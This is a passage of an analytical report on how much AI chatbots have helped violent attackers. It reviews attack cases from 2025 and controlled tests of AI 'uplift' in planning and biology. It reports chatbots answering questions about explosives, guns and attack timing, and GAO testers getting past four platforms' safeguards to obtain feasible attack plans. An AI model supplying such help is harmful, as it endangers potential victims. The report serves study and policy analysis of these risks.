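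Better evidence of a chatbot's contribution would be a record of a plotter who got stuck, tried other sources without success, and then solved the problem with the chatbot's help. Published accounts of attacks mostly list the plotter's questions and seldom include what he already knew or which answers he used.

These five cases are among the best known, but the evidence that AI was involved varies in quality.

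| Case | People killed, excluding attackers | Main public evidence of chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, 1 January 2025 | 0 | Police statements; the attacker died |
| Florida State University, 17 April 2025 | 2 | Chat records released by prosecutors; the accused pleaded not guilty |
| Palm Springs, 17 May 2025 | 0 | An FBI allegation; the attacker died, as did a man charged with helping him |
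| Pirkkala, 20 May 2025 | 0 | Published accounts of the attacker's preparations |
| Red Fort, Delhi, 10 November 2025 | More than 12 | Findings by Tech Against Terrorism |

Nearly all the deaths in the table come from Red Fort, where there is little public evidence about AI's role. If Tech Against Terrorism's count includes both that attack and the Tumbler Ridge shooting, they account for at least 20 of its roughly 70 deaths. Misjudging AI's role in one or two attacks could therefore greatly change an estimate of the harm it has done.

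### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

Matthew Livelsberger, a serving American special forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the vehicle exploded. Several bystanders had minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and what he could legally buy. The local sheriff called it the first US case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build such a device. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given information already public online and had warned against harmful or illegal activity.

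Livelsberger asked mainly about instructions and, to a lesser extent, access to materials. He had money, a vehicle, legal access to guns and long military experience, so he lacked much less than most plotters. But a special forces career doesn't prove that he already knew how to make this device, and his questions suggest some gaps. He could probably have filled them elsewhere, given his background and the public sources OpenAI described. In his notes, he called the explosion a wake-up call and denied that it was terrorism, so it's hard to say what a more successful attack would have meant to him.

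Guy Bartkus died when he bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four other people. The FBI alleged that he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Federal prosecutors charged Daniel Park with sending him materials and said that Park had stayed at Bartkus's home for about two weeks earlier in the year. Park died in custody before trial, so no court tested the allegations against him or established what the chatbot had contributed.

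If the allegations are true, Bartkus had help from both a person and a chatbot. The person eased a limit that the chatbot could not, because he supplied materials as well as information. The two men could also have worked out whatever the chatbot told Bartkus by themselves or from a manual. Of the cases in which one person carried out the attack, Palm Springs and Las Vegas are still the most likely to have involved useful technical advice, because their methods required more knowledge than a shooting or a stabbing. There is no public evidence in either case that the attacker had failed without AI and then succeeded with it.

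There is even less evidence in a third American case. According to Wells, police arrested a man in June 2025 for throwing a home-made explosive device onto subway tracks in New York, and he said he had "used AI" to help make it. His own statement is poor evidence of how much AI helped him.

### Florida State University

The Florida case is much better documented. A gunman killed two people on the university's Tallahassee campus and wounded several others. Phoenix Ikner, a 21-year-old student, has pleaded not guilty to murder and attempted murder. Payne (2025) reported that a judge had moved his trial to 19 October 2026 and that prosecutors intended to seek the death penalty.

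WKMG's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) draws on a year of Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT, which the station obtained from the state attorney's office. Many were about loneliness, dating, exercise and video games. When he asked about his mental health, ChatGPT sometimes suggested seeing a counsellor or contacting a crisis line. He had been asking about terrorism since 2024, and in March 2025 he asked about past mass shootings. In April he asked how the country would react to a shooting at his university, how certain guns worked, and when the student union was busiest.

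WKMG writes that the question about the country's reaction appears to have set off the plan. The order of the messages doesn't establish this, since someone who had already decided to attack might have asked the same thing. Prosecutors have entered more than 200 AI messages into evidence (WYSU, 2026), out of the thousands of exchanges that WKMG obtained. They will have chosen the most incriminating ones, which may make the chatbot seem more central to his life than it was.

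In the multiplication model, the practical questions related to skill and opportunity, and the questions about publicity may have affected persistence. Investigators say the gunman used the former service weapon of Ikner's stepmother, a sheriff's deputy, so the chatbot did not give him access to a gun. The sheriff said after the shooting that Ikner had taken part in his office's training programs. As a student, Ikner could also see when the campus was crowded.

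If the prosecution's account is right, he could probably have carried out the attack without ChatGPT. It is harder to say whether he would have chosen the same time and place, and a small change in either could have changed the number of victims. It is harder still to say whether he would have attacked at all. A factual answer about how much attention an attack would get might encourage a person who wants to be noticed, even if it is neutrally worded.

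Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges that ChatGPT advised Ikner on guns, ammunition and timing, and he has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). In September he asked a judge to halt the company's development of new models until it adds safety measures, according to Kveglis (2026) in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*.

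OpenAI says it is not responsible for the Florida State University shooting and that it shared information with law enforcement on its own initiative (Fortune, 2026). According to *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026), its spokesman said the chatbot gave factual answers that were widely available from public sources and did not encourage illegal or harmful activity. This defence carries some weight on whether ChatGPT gave the gunman instructions he couldn't have found elsewhere, but it doesn't settle whether the answers affected his motivation or whether having them all in one conversation made planning easier.

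Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the shooting, is suing OpenAI. She argues that the company should have designed ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to investigate. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known of the plan and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi replies that constitutional free speech protections do not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

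Joshi compares what happened with a world in which Ikner used ChatGPT and OpenAI raised the alarm. Measuring AI's contribution requires a different comparison, with a world in which he never used a chatbot and OpenAI had no messages to report. It could be true both that the attack would have happened without ChatGPT and that a warning from OpenAI could have prevented it. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits raise the same possibility.

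### Pirkkala

A 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. All three survived. According to Wells, he had used generative AI to draft a manifesto and prepare for the attack.

A knife is easy to get and needs almost no instruction, and a pupil can enter his own school, so the chatbot could add little to the boy's instructions, skill or opportunity. If it made a difference, it was probably by helping him persist. Writing a manifesto gives a person a justification to return to and an audience to imagine, and a chatbot makes the writing easier. But Breivik wrote about 1,500 pages without a chatbot. A boy who took the trouble to write a manifesto may already have been strongly committed, in which case the manifesto was more a result of his commitment than a cause of it.

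An article published by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) argues that analysts should stop treating chatbots only as instruments, because a chatbot can also be an environment that shapes a person's grievance, identity, fixation and intent, even if no extremist is directing the process. The article applies this idea to the Las Vegas, Pirkkala, Palm Springs and Tumbler Ridge cases, and to a knife attack in the Israeli town of Tira.

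This is a fair objection to asking only whether the same facts were available elsewhere. A search engine could have supplied many of them, but it would not have kept up a conversation about a user's resentments. The cases of Chail and Gavalas make the idea plausible, but evidence from a cluster of attackers has the same weakness as the studies of leakage. Many lonely and angry people talk to chatbots for months, and nobody can tell whether the conversations make violence more or less likely without knowing what happens to the rest of them.

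### Red Fort

On 10 November 2025 a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi, killing more than a dozen people. The research organisation Tech Against Terrorism found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT beforehand to research explosives, according to *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026). This is not a court finding.

Indian police linked the explosion to a network that included several doctors. In the days before the explosion, they had arrested some of its members and seized a large store of explosive material. The network was too big to be a small cell. It had several educated members, money, vehicles and storage space, so its members faced different limits from someone working alone.

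The research concerned instructions, which the Delhi group needed because a medical education doesn't teach bomb-making. The doctor among the failed London and Glasgow bombers of 2007 had the same problem. But Indian media reported that investigators also suspected handlers abroad of coaching the Delhi group. If so, the group had a human source for whatever ChatGPT told it, and its members may have trusted that source more. The explosion would probably have been possible without AI, although AI could have saved the group time or corrected a mistake. To learn whether it did, investigators would need to compare the dated conversations with the group's progress.

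### Boko Haram

The best evidence that AI has improved a violent organisation's operations comes from northeastern Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge published a study of Boko Haram in July 2026. According to Ingram, she drew on 57 interviews with 27 people who had left that group or a rival faction, Islamic State West Africa Province. They described using AI to plan raids, repair weapons and organise supplies.

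ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that factions set up dedicated AI teams of five to 20 people. From about 2023, Islamic State trainers taught these teams in person and online, and supplied laptops and paid subscriptions. Leaders allowed only trusted and trained operators to use the tools, according to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026). The operators could compare answers and pass them to people with combat experience, who could judge whether the answers made sense.

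The group could also practise. In one case, fighters used AI to work out a dangerous manoeuvre for getting past a military base's defences. Mechanics adapted their equipment, and riders rehearsed on a course they had built. The Decoder reports that eighteen fighters died in training and eight succeeded. According to Ingram's account, the survivors then took part in capturing the base.

If those 26 were everyone who tried, about 31 percent succeeded. A commander willing to lose 18 men ended up with eight who had the skill, but one person attempting the same thing would have had a 69 percent chance of dying before the attack began. Both would have received the same advice, but only the group could learn from a death. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* describes another former member's recollection that AI-assisted analysis had led the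 group to reorganise its raiding parties. A lone attacker rarely carries out a second raid, so he has little chance to apply what he learned from the first.

The study is strong evidence that the group used and valued AI, but weaker evidence of how much AI helped. The 57 interviews come from 27 people, so they are not 57 independent accounts. People who have left an armed group may exaggerate its sophistication to seem important, or credit AI with ideas that came from comrades they want to protect. They also remember striking successes better than useless answers. Researchers can compare accounts, but testimony from one side can't show how a raid would have gone without AI.

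The timing makes it harder to isolate AI's effect. The Islamic State's trainers, equipment and advice arrived alongside the AI tools, and the fighters were gaining experience throughout. Any of these could have improved their raids. Juelich acknowledges the limits of her research and calls for further study.

Most of the AI use she describes dates from 2024. AI companies told The New York Times that their safeguards have improved considerably since then, though ASIS calls this debatable. If so, the study could overstate the help a mainstream chatbot would now give. Models have also become more capable, so any help they did give could be more useful than the study suggests.

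### The case against exaggerated expectations

Broekaert and Clarke argue that AI has so far extended what terrorists already did, by speeding up propaganda and making planning a little easier. They think terrorism analysts too easily assume that extremists will master each new technology and that the results will be catastrophic. CSIS also expects AI's effect to be more limited than pessimists fear.

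Broekaert and Clarke's evidence comes mainly from the Islamic State's online network. Supporters have used AI to make images, chants and news bulletins and to translate texts, but Broekaert and Clarke found little evidence that this had increased the group's audience or brought in recruits. In June 2025 the magazine of Islamic State Khorasan Province said every Muslim had a religious duty to use AI, then withdrew the claim. Its guidance, which included using AI to come up with ideas for a modest-fashion business, showed a shallow understanding of the technology.

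On the group's main chat server, supporters discussed asking AI for help with weapons and cyberattacks. Broekaert and Clarke saw far more proposals than working results, but they could not see private channels, where a competent plotter might be more likely to share his work. There may therefore have been more working results than they saw. An amateurish magazine is also a poor guide to what a skilled individual could do.

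Wells reached a similar conclusion in September 2025. He wrote that AI did not seem to have provided an ability that would have been hard to get another way in any of the cases then public. He contrasted terrorists, who had been slow to adopt AI, with organised criminals, for whom it had already made fraud easier. Both groups can use the same free tools, but a fraudster can attempt thousands of deceptions and keep whatever works, while a lone attacker usually gets one attempt and so has good reason to stay with a method he trusts.

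Both arguments are compatible with chatbots becoming important later. Broekaert and Clarke think it almost certain that more Islamic State-inspired attackers will seek personalised advice from chatbots, which could take over much of the work of virtual planners. They also recall that analysts once dismissed warnings about drones because they imagined terrorists copying large American military aircraft, but the Islamic State instead adapted small commercial drones.

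### The reply from the recent record

Events have weakened the claim that violent extremists are slow to adopt AI. Red Fort, Tumbler Ridge and the Boko Haram study all came after Wells wrote. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) found a notable rise in plots whose perpetrators used AI to learn, to visualise an attack and to refine their plans in conversation. Broekaert also co-wrote the sceptical argument, and the two positions are compatible because a tool can be common and still make little difference.

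The strongest evidence for a real effect is that Boko Haram's factions assigned people to AI teams and kept using those teams, even though they already had manuals, veterans and foreign trainers. A group at war has reason to abandon a tool that gets its members killed for nothing, though organisations do sometimes waste money on fashionable technology. This reasoning applies less well to a lone actor, who may turn to a chatbot only because he uses it for everything else.

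Advice can also have an effect when the information is public, because a plotter who finds it sooner has less time to change his mind. In the earlier example in which 20 percent of plotters give up each month, 26 percent are still committed after six months and 41 percent after four. A chatbot that shortened preparation from six months to four would therefore increase the number who finish preparing by 56 percent, even if it revealed nothing secret. No published case shows a chatbot saving that much time, but testing only for new knowledge would miss such an effect.

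Broekaert and Clarke warn that small gains can add up. If AI raised each of the five probabilities in the multiplication model by 5 percent of its current value, the number of attacks would rise by about 28 percent, though each gain would be hard to spot in a case file. The conversations also leave evidence, as they did in Vienna. If AI raised the first four probabilities by the same proportion but lowered the chance of escaping detection by a fifth, the number of attacks would fall by about 3 percent.

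## Tests of what AI help adds

Case files record what plotters asked chatbots, but they can't show how well the same people would have done without that help. Tests can give a better estimate, because a researcher can decide who gets AI help and compare the results. Most published tests don't make this comparison. Many measure only whether a chatbot will respond to a dangerous request, yet people often cite them as proof that chatbots make attackers more capable.

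### Three questions

A model may refuse a harmful request, answer it wrongly or answer it correctly. Even a correct answer adds nothing unless the person achieves more with it than they would have with a search engine, a book or a video. Researchers call this extra success "uplift".

Two watchdogs have mainly tested which questions chatbots will answer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for the US Congress, describes its covert test in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Tech Against Terrorism ran a larger test, according to DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026).

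Two controlled studies have measured how much large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, help beginners with biology tasks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the beginners did practical work in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), they worked on problems at a computer.

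| Test | Will a model answer? | Is the answer sound? | Does a person achieve more with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Tested on four platforms | Experts assessed the plans | Not tested |
| Tech Against Terrorism | Tested on 27 models | Researchers judged whether answers were usable | Not tested |
| Hong and colleagues | Not tested | Visible only through people's results | Tested in a laboratory |
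| Zhang and colleagues | Touched on | Scored against known answers | Tested at a computer |

### The Government Accountability Office test

In spring 2026, at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, GAO staff tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most used platforms at the time. They randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, an attack meant to kill many people or one meant to cause economic damage. The companies did not know about the test.

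In less than 12 hours, each platform produced a plan that GAO judged feasible. All four platforms' safeguards intervened at some point, but the testers got past them. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, who also advised on which parts it could safely verify. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so "feasible" means that knowledgeable people thought they would work.

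GAO concluded that the platforms had assembled this existing information in hours instead of weeks or months. The test provides little support for that claim of uplift. GAO's description of its method mentions no second team doing the same work without AI, so "weeks or months" appears to be an estimate. GAO's staff could also consult experts, which a lone plotter usually can't, and GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

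If the estimate is right, the time saved could matter even though the information was public, because plotters would have less time to change their minds. But this applies only to people who would otherwise have spent weeks or months on research, and most lone attackers choose methods that need little research. Plotters with a finished plan would also still have to carry it out.

GAO tested each platform only once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), so the test shows that the safeguards could fail but not how often they do. All four attempts succeeded, which would happen about one time in 20 even if each attempt had only a 47 percent chance of working.

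### How the companies responded

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that they had improved their products since the test. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) also quotes Anthropic as saying that it assumes any single protection can fail, so it uses several layers. Anthropic disputed the comparison between the models. With one attempt per platform and two different scenarios, the test can't show which company's safeguards are best.

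One company told GAO how its model had handled more than 300 of the test prompts. The model had given harmless answers to about a third, refused another third, and steered the conversation towards something less harmful in the rest. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology, replied that the testers had still obtained what they wanted.

Walsh is right that a user who keeps asking needs to succeed only once, so the share of prompts refused is a poor measure of protection. But each of the roughly 100 refusals was also a sign to the company that something was wrong. If a real plotter were refused about as often, a provider that reviewed the refusals would have a good chance of noticing him. Whether that stopped him would depend on the provider's rules for contacting the police.

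Hassan concluded that a bad actor will eventually use AI to carry out a major attack unless Congress acts. The GAO test isn't strong evidence for that prediction, though it may turn out to be true. The test shows that a plan is easy to get, which matters most if would-be attackers are failing because they lack one.

### Tech Against Terrorism's test

Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real cases of terrorist use. That is about 85 requests per model, compared with GAO's single attempt at a plan. The researchers judged that 32 percent of the requests drew "genuinely usable" information.

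This result is the share of requests that chatbots answered, but DW introduces it by writing that about a third of chatbots might help a terrorist. The figure would be the same whether a third of the models answered every request and the rest answered none, or every model answered a third of the requests. A different mix of requests could also have produced a different figure from the same models.

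"Usable" describes only the answer itself. A request could count towards the 32 percent even if the same facts were on the first page of a web search, and nobody tested whether a novice could follow the answer.

GMA's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* reports a smaller test in which researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence. Leading chatbots helped them. This is a serious failure of safeguards, but this test, too, did not measure how much more a real 13-year-old could do with the answers.

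Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, told DW that a determined person will eventually find most information anyway, but that models make the search faster, easier and more complete, so people who lacked time or ability can get much further. Rueben Dass, whose count of coached plots was cited earlier, agreed that AI might provide information faster but doubted that it would make attacks more successful or much more frequent. Hadley and Dass disagree about uplift, which neither watchdog measured.

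### Novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with practical biology. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Because of the random assignment, the groups were likely similar at the start, so a large difference at the end would probably be due to AI.

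The trial lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Without a teacher, participants attempted five tasks that together model laboratory work with viruses. The AI group could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally screen for dangerous biology switched off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

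The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

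The trial therefore found no significant difference, but it couldn't rule out an important one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on when models refuse biology requests, also notes that the high failure rates reduced the trial's statistical power. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 500 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

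Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at the basic task of growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. If AI had no effect, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur about 6 percent of the time. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was larger and statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

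Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 85 percent probability of at least some benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. AI seems to have helped beginners get started and go further, but not enough to clearly increase the number who finished.

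Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, which fits the earlier point that people learn some skills better from a demonstration than from text. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or a chatbot. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the task to depend on personal instruction.

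### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found much larger gains on problems that people could solve at a computer. They recruited two groups of biology novices. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months. They switched between AI access and the internet alone, so the researchers could compare each person's results with and without AI. Another 47 people, with technical backgrounds and programming experience, mostly did one coding task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

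The novices answered about 5 percent of questions correctly with the internet alone and over 17 percent with AI, so they were about three and a half times as likely to be right with AI. That is a large gain, but even with AI they got more than four out of five questions wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate with AI, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats that wording. However, 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

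Novices with AI scored higher than experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had also tried. On one virology test, the average scores were 28 percent for novices with AI, 22 percent for experts and 5 percent for novices without AI. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so the comparison doesn't show that a chatbot turns a novice into an expert. But more time doesn't explain the novices' gain from AI, because novices without AI also had ample time and still did badly.

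AI gave no advantage in one of the eight sets of tasks, where participants with AI scored 53 percent and those without it scored 58 percent. Everyone had received the most important research paper for that task, which Zhang and colleagues suggest removed much of what AI would otherwise have contributed. This explanation is uncertain because mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the set. If it is right, much of the benefit of AI lies in finding and interpreting the right source, and would be smaller for someone who already has that source.

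The novices had trouble judging whether their answers were right. When they said they were completely certain, those with AI were right only about 45 percent of the time, and those without it about 35 percent. Most participants with AI tried to check the models' answers, but the models often scored higher on their own than with a novice's help. Misplaced confidence could hinder a plotter, who might act on a wrong answer without looking further.

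About 90 percent of the participants with AI mentioned no difficulty with the models' safeguards, though the models did refuse some requests. This is indirect evidence about whether models will answer, because it relies on what participants chose to mention.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies mainly used models from the same companies and the same few months of 2025, so the models don't explain the difference. Chance may explain part of it. At a baseline success rate of 5 percent, the odds ratios in the computer study imply that AI multiplied the chance of a correct answer by 2.4 to 5.3. In the laboratory study, the estimated multiplier for a typical task ranged from 0.74 to 2.62. These ranges barely overlap, so part of the difference probably comes from the kind of work.

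The task in the computer study was to answer questions, so a participant could ask a model and submit its reply. About 80 percent of those with AI reported getting direct answers to key questions. Participants in the laboratory had to turn each answer into a physical result, and a good explanation didn't guarantee that they could do what it described.

The 1/p rule from the multiplication model helps to show whether AI had little room to improve results or had room but didn't help. Novices using only the internet got 5 percent of the written questions right, which left room for a twentyfold improvement, and AI produced some of it. In the laboratory, 6.6 percent of the internet group completed the core tasks, which left room for about a fifteenfold improvement, but AI made no detectable difference. It seems that AI did little to help with whatever stopped most of the laboratory participants.

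A lack of practical skill is the obvious explanation, but some of the instructions were also poor. On one task, the models often got technical details wrong. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the right ones at about the same rate. Hong and colleagues also found that people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, which counts against the idea that participants didn't use it enough. They may not have known what to ask or which answers to trust.

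*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI help than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. This is plausible, but the laboratory trial found no clear evidence that earlier experience changed the benefit. The trial could test this only for growing cells, and nearly all participants had little experience, so it could easily have missed such an effect.

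Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI may be lowering the barrier of expertise and tacit knowledge. Their results support the claim about expertise much better than the one about tacit knowledge, because they tested whether people could produce correct answers and working code, and nobody in their study handled any equipment.

### What newer tests and developers report

AI models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, but newer trials haven't settled how much more they help beginners. In November 2026, the developer Reflection published a small trial in its *Beam Model Technical Report*. Novices worked on a written plan for a dangerous biological project using either Reflection's new model, Beam, or an existing model, Kimi K3. One participant's result was an outlier that could distort the comparison. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift.

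That conclusion is stronger than the design can support. Comparing two models can show whether the new one adds to the risk from the old one, a reasonable question before a release, but not whether either is better than the internet alone. If both helped a lot, their users would still have similar scores. With a small sample and one extreme result, the trial should be called inconclusive rather than taken as evidence of no effect. It also involved no laboratory work, though Reflection is beginning trials that include it.

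Anthropic is more worried about its own models. In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), the company judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the higher threshold of replacing the rare expert talent needed to develop a new kind of weapon.

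Anthropic's judgement is consistent with the laboratory trial. The company was assessing a newer model, and the person it had in mind knew more than most of the trial's participants. It was also deciding what precautions to take, so it had reason to act before anyone had shown that a beginner would succeed. Its judgement is therefore a poor estimate of how often such a person would finish.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes test results from the system card for Mythos 5.2, a model Anthropic released in November. Anthropic asked teams that included experts to attempt difficult research exercises with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Yet no team scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at searching the literature and at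 computation, but it overestimated how original its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

As in the GAO test, the time saved is an estimate by people who knew that AI had helped, not a comparison with a team that worked without it. Most participants also thought they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. But people can misjudge how much AI speeds them up, as the declining enthusiasm in the laboratory trial suggests.

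Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI releases closely, agreed, but he doubted that this kind of exercise would show in advance when a model would make a sudden leap. His doubt seems fair, because an exercise that relies on graders' impressions has no fixed score at which the company must conclude that a model has crossed the threshold.

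The publicly available model may give less help than these exercises suggest. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has fewer restrictions and organisations must apply for access. How much this reduces the risk depends on how well the safeguards work, which neither controlled study was designed to measure.

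### What the 2025 results can still tell us

The effect sizes are the most dated part of the 2025 studies. Hong and colleagues' upper estimate of a 2.6-fold improvement applies to models from mid-2025, and they warn against treating their results as a worst case. A newer model that made fewer technical mistakes could have helped the people who received bad advice. Users may also have become better at asking questions. The computer study's figure of 17 percent is probably too low for today's models, since the 2025 models often did better alone than with a novice.

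The results for people without AI are much less outdated. They show that beginners could learn one laboratory skill surprisingly well from the internet, but that very few could complete a longer sequence of tasks. Experts wrongly predicted that AI would more than double the success rate in the laboratory, partly because models did so well on written tests. Models now do even better on such tests, so someone might easily make the same mistake again.

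For most lone attacks, however, these biology studies are relevant only by analogy. They concern some of the most demanding work an attacker could attempt, and the laboratory trial gave participants a working laboratory and supplies, which a plotter would have to find without attracting attention. If AI helps only modestly with difficult practical work, it should help even less with methods that most people can already use. But a method of medium difficulty, in which a few mistakes now stop a beginner, might leave more room for improvement than either extreme. No published trial has tested such a method, and one would be hard to justify.

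### Why no ethical trial can measure persistence

None of these tests addresses persistence, the limit that may matter most. Everyone in the laboratory trial had a legitimate reason to be there. The researchers paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and 64 people in each group attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. AI therefore made no difference to attendance. But an attacker would have no pay or safe laboratory and could be arrested at any time, so the trial can't show whether a chatbot would keep a frightened or hesitant person committed to violence.

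A direct test would require researchers to take people who already intended to attack someone, give some of them an encouraging chatbot, and wait to see who in each group went ahead. No ethics committee could approve this, because the outcome measured would be the injury or death of people who had never agreed to take part. The researchers would also have to step in when a participant began to prepare, and then they could not learn whether he would have given up by himself.

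Testing ordinary volunteers avoids that danger, but they lack the intention that the study is about. A volunteer can pretend to want revenge, as the analysts in the tests of companion chatbots did, but he has no real resolve for a chatbot to strengthen or weaken. Researchers could measure how long he keeps working on a frustrating puzzle with encouragement from AI, but he loses nothing by giving up on a puzzle, whereas an attacker who gives up may have to abandon a grievance he has built his life around. A direct test of whether chatbots create violent intent would require researchers to try to make peaceful volunteers want to hurt someone, which they could not ethically do.

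A trial of a chatbot designed to calm people down would be easier to defend if everyone in it also received normal care and staff acted on any threat. It could show whether participants reported less anger, but it would be unlikely to show an effect on violence because attacks are so rare. Suppose that 1 percent of participants would otherwise attack someone within a year, an invented figure that is probably very high. A trial would need more than 9,000 people to have a good chance of detecting that the chatbot had halved that rate, and the staff's duty to intervene would prevent many of the attacks that the researchers needed to count. Even a successful trial would measure only how well a chatbot can discourage violence, and a chatbot that encourages violence could have a larger or smaller effect.
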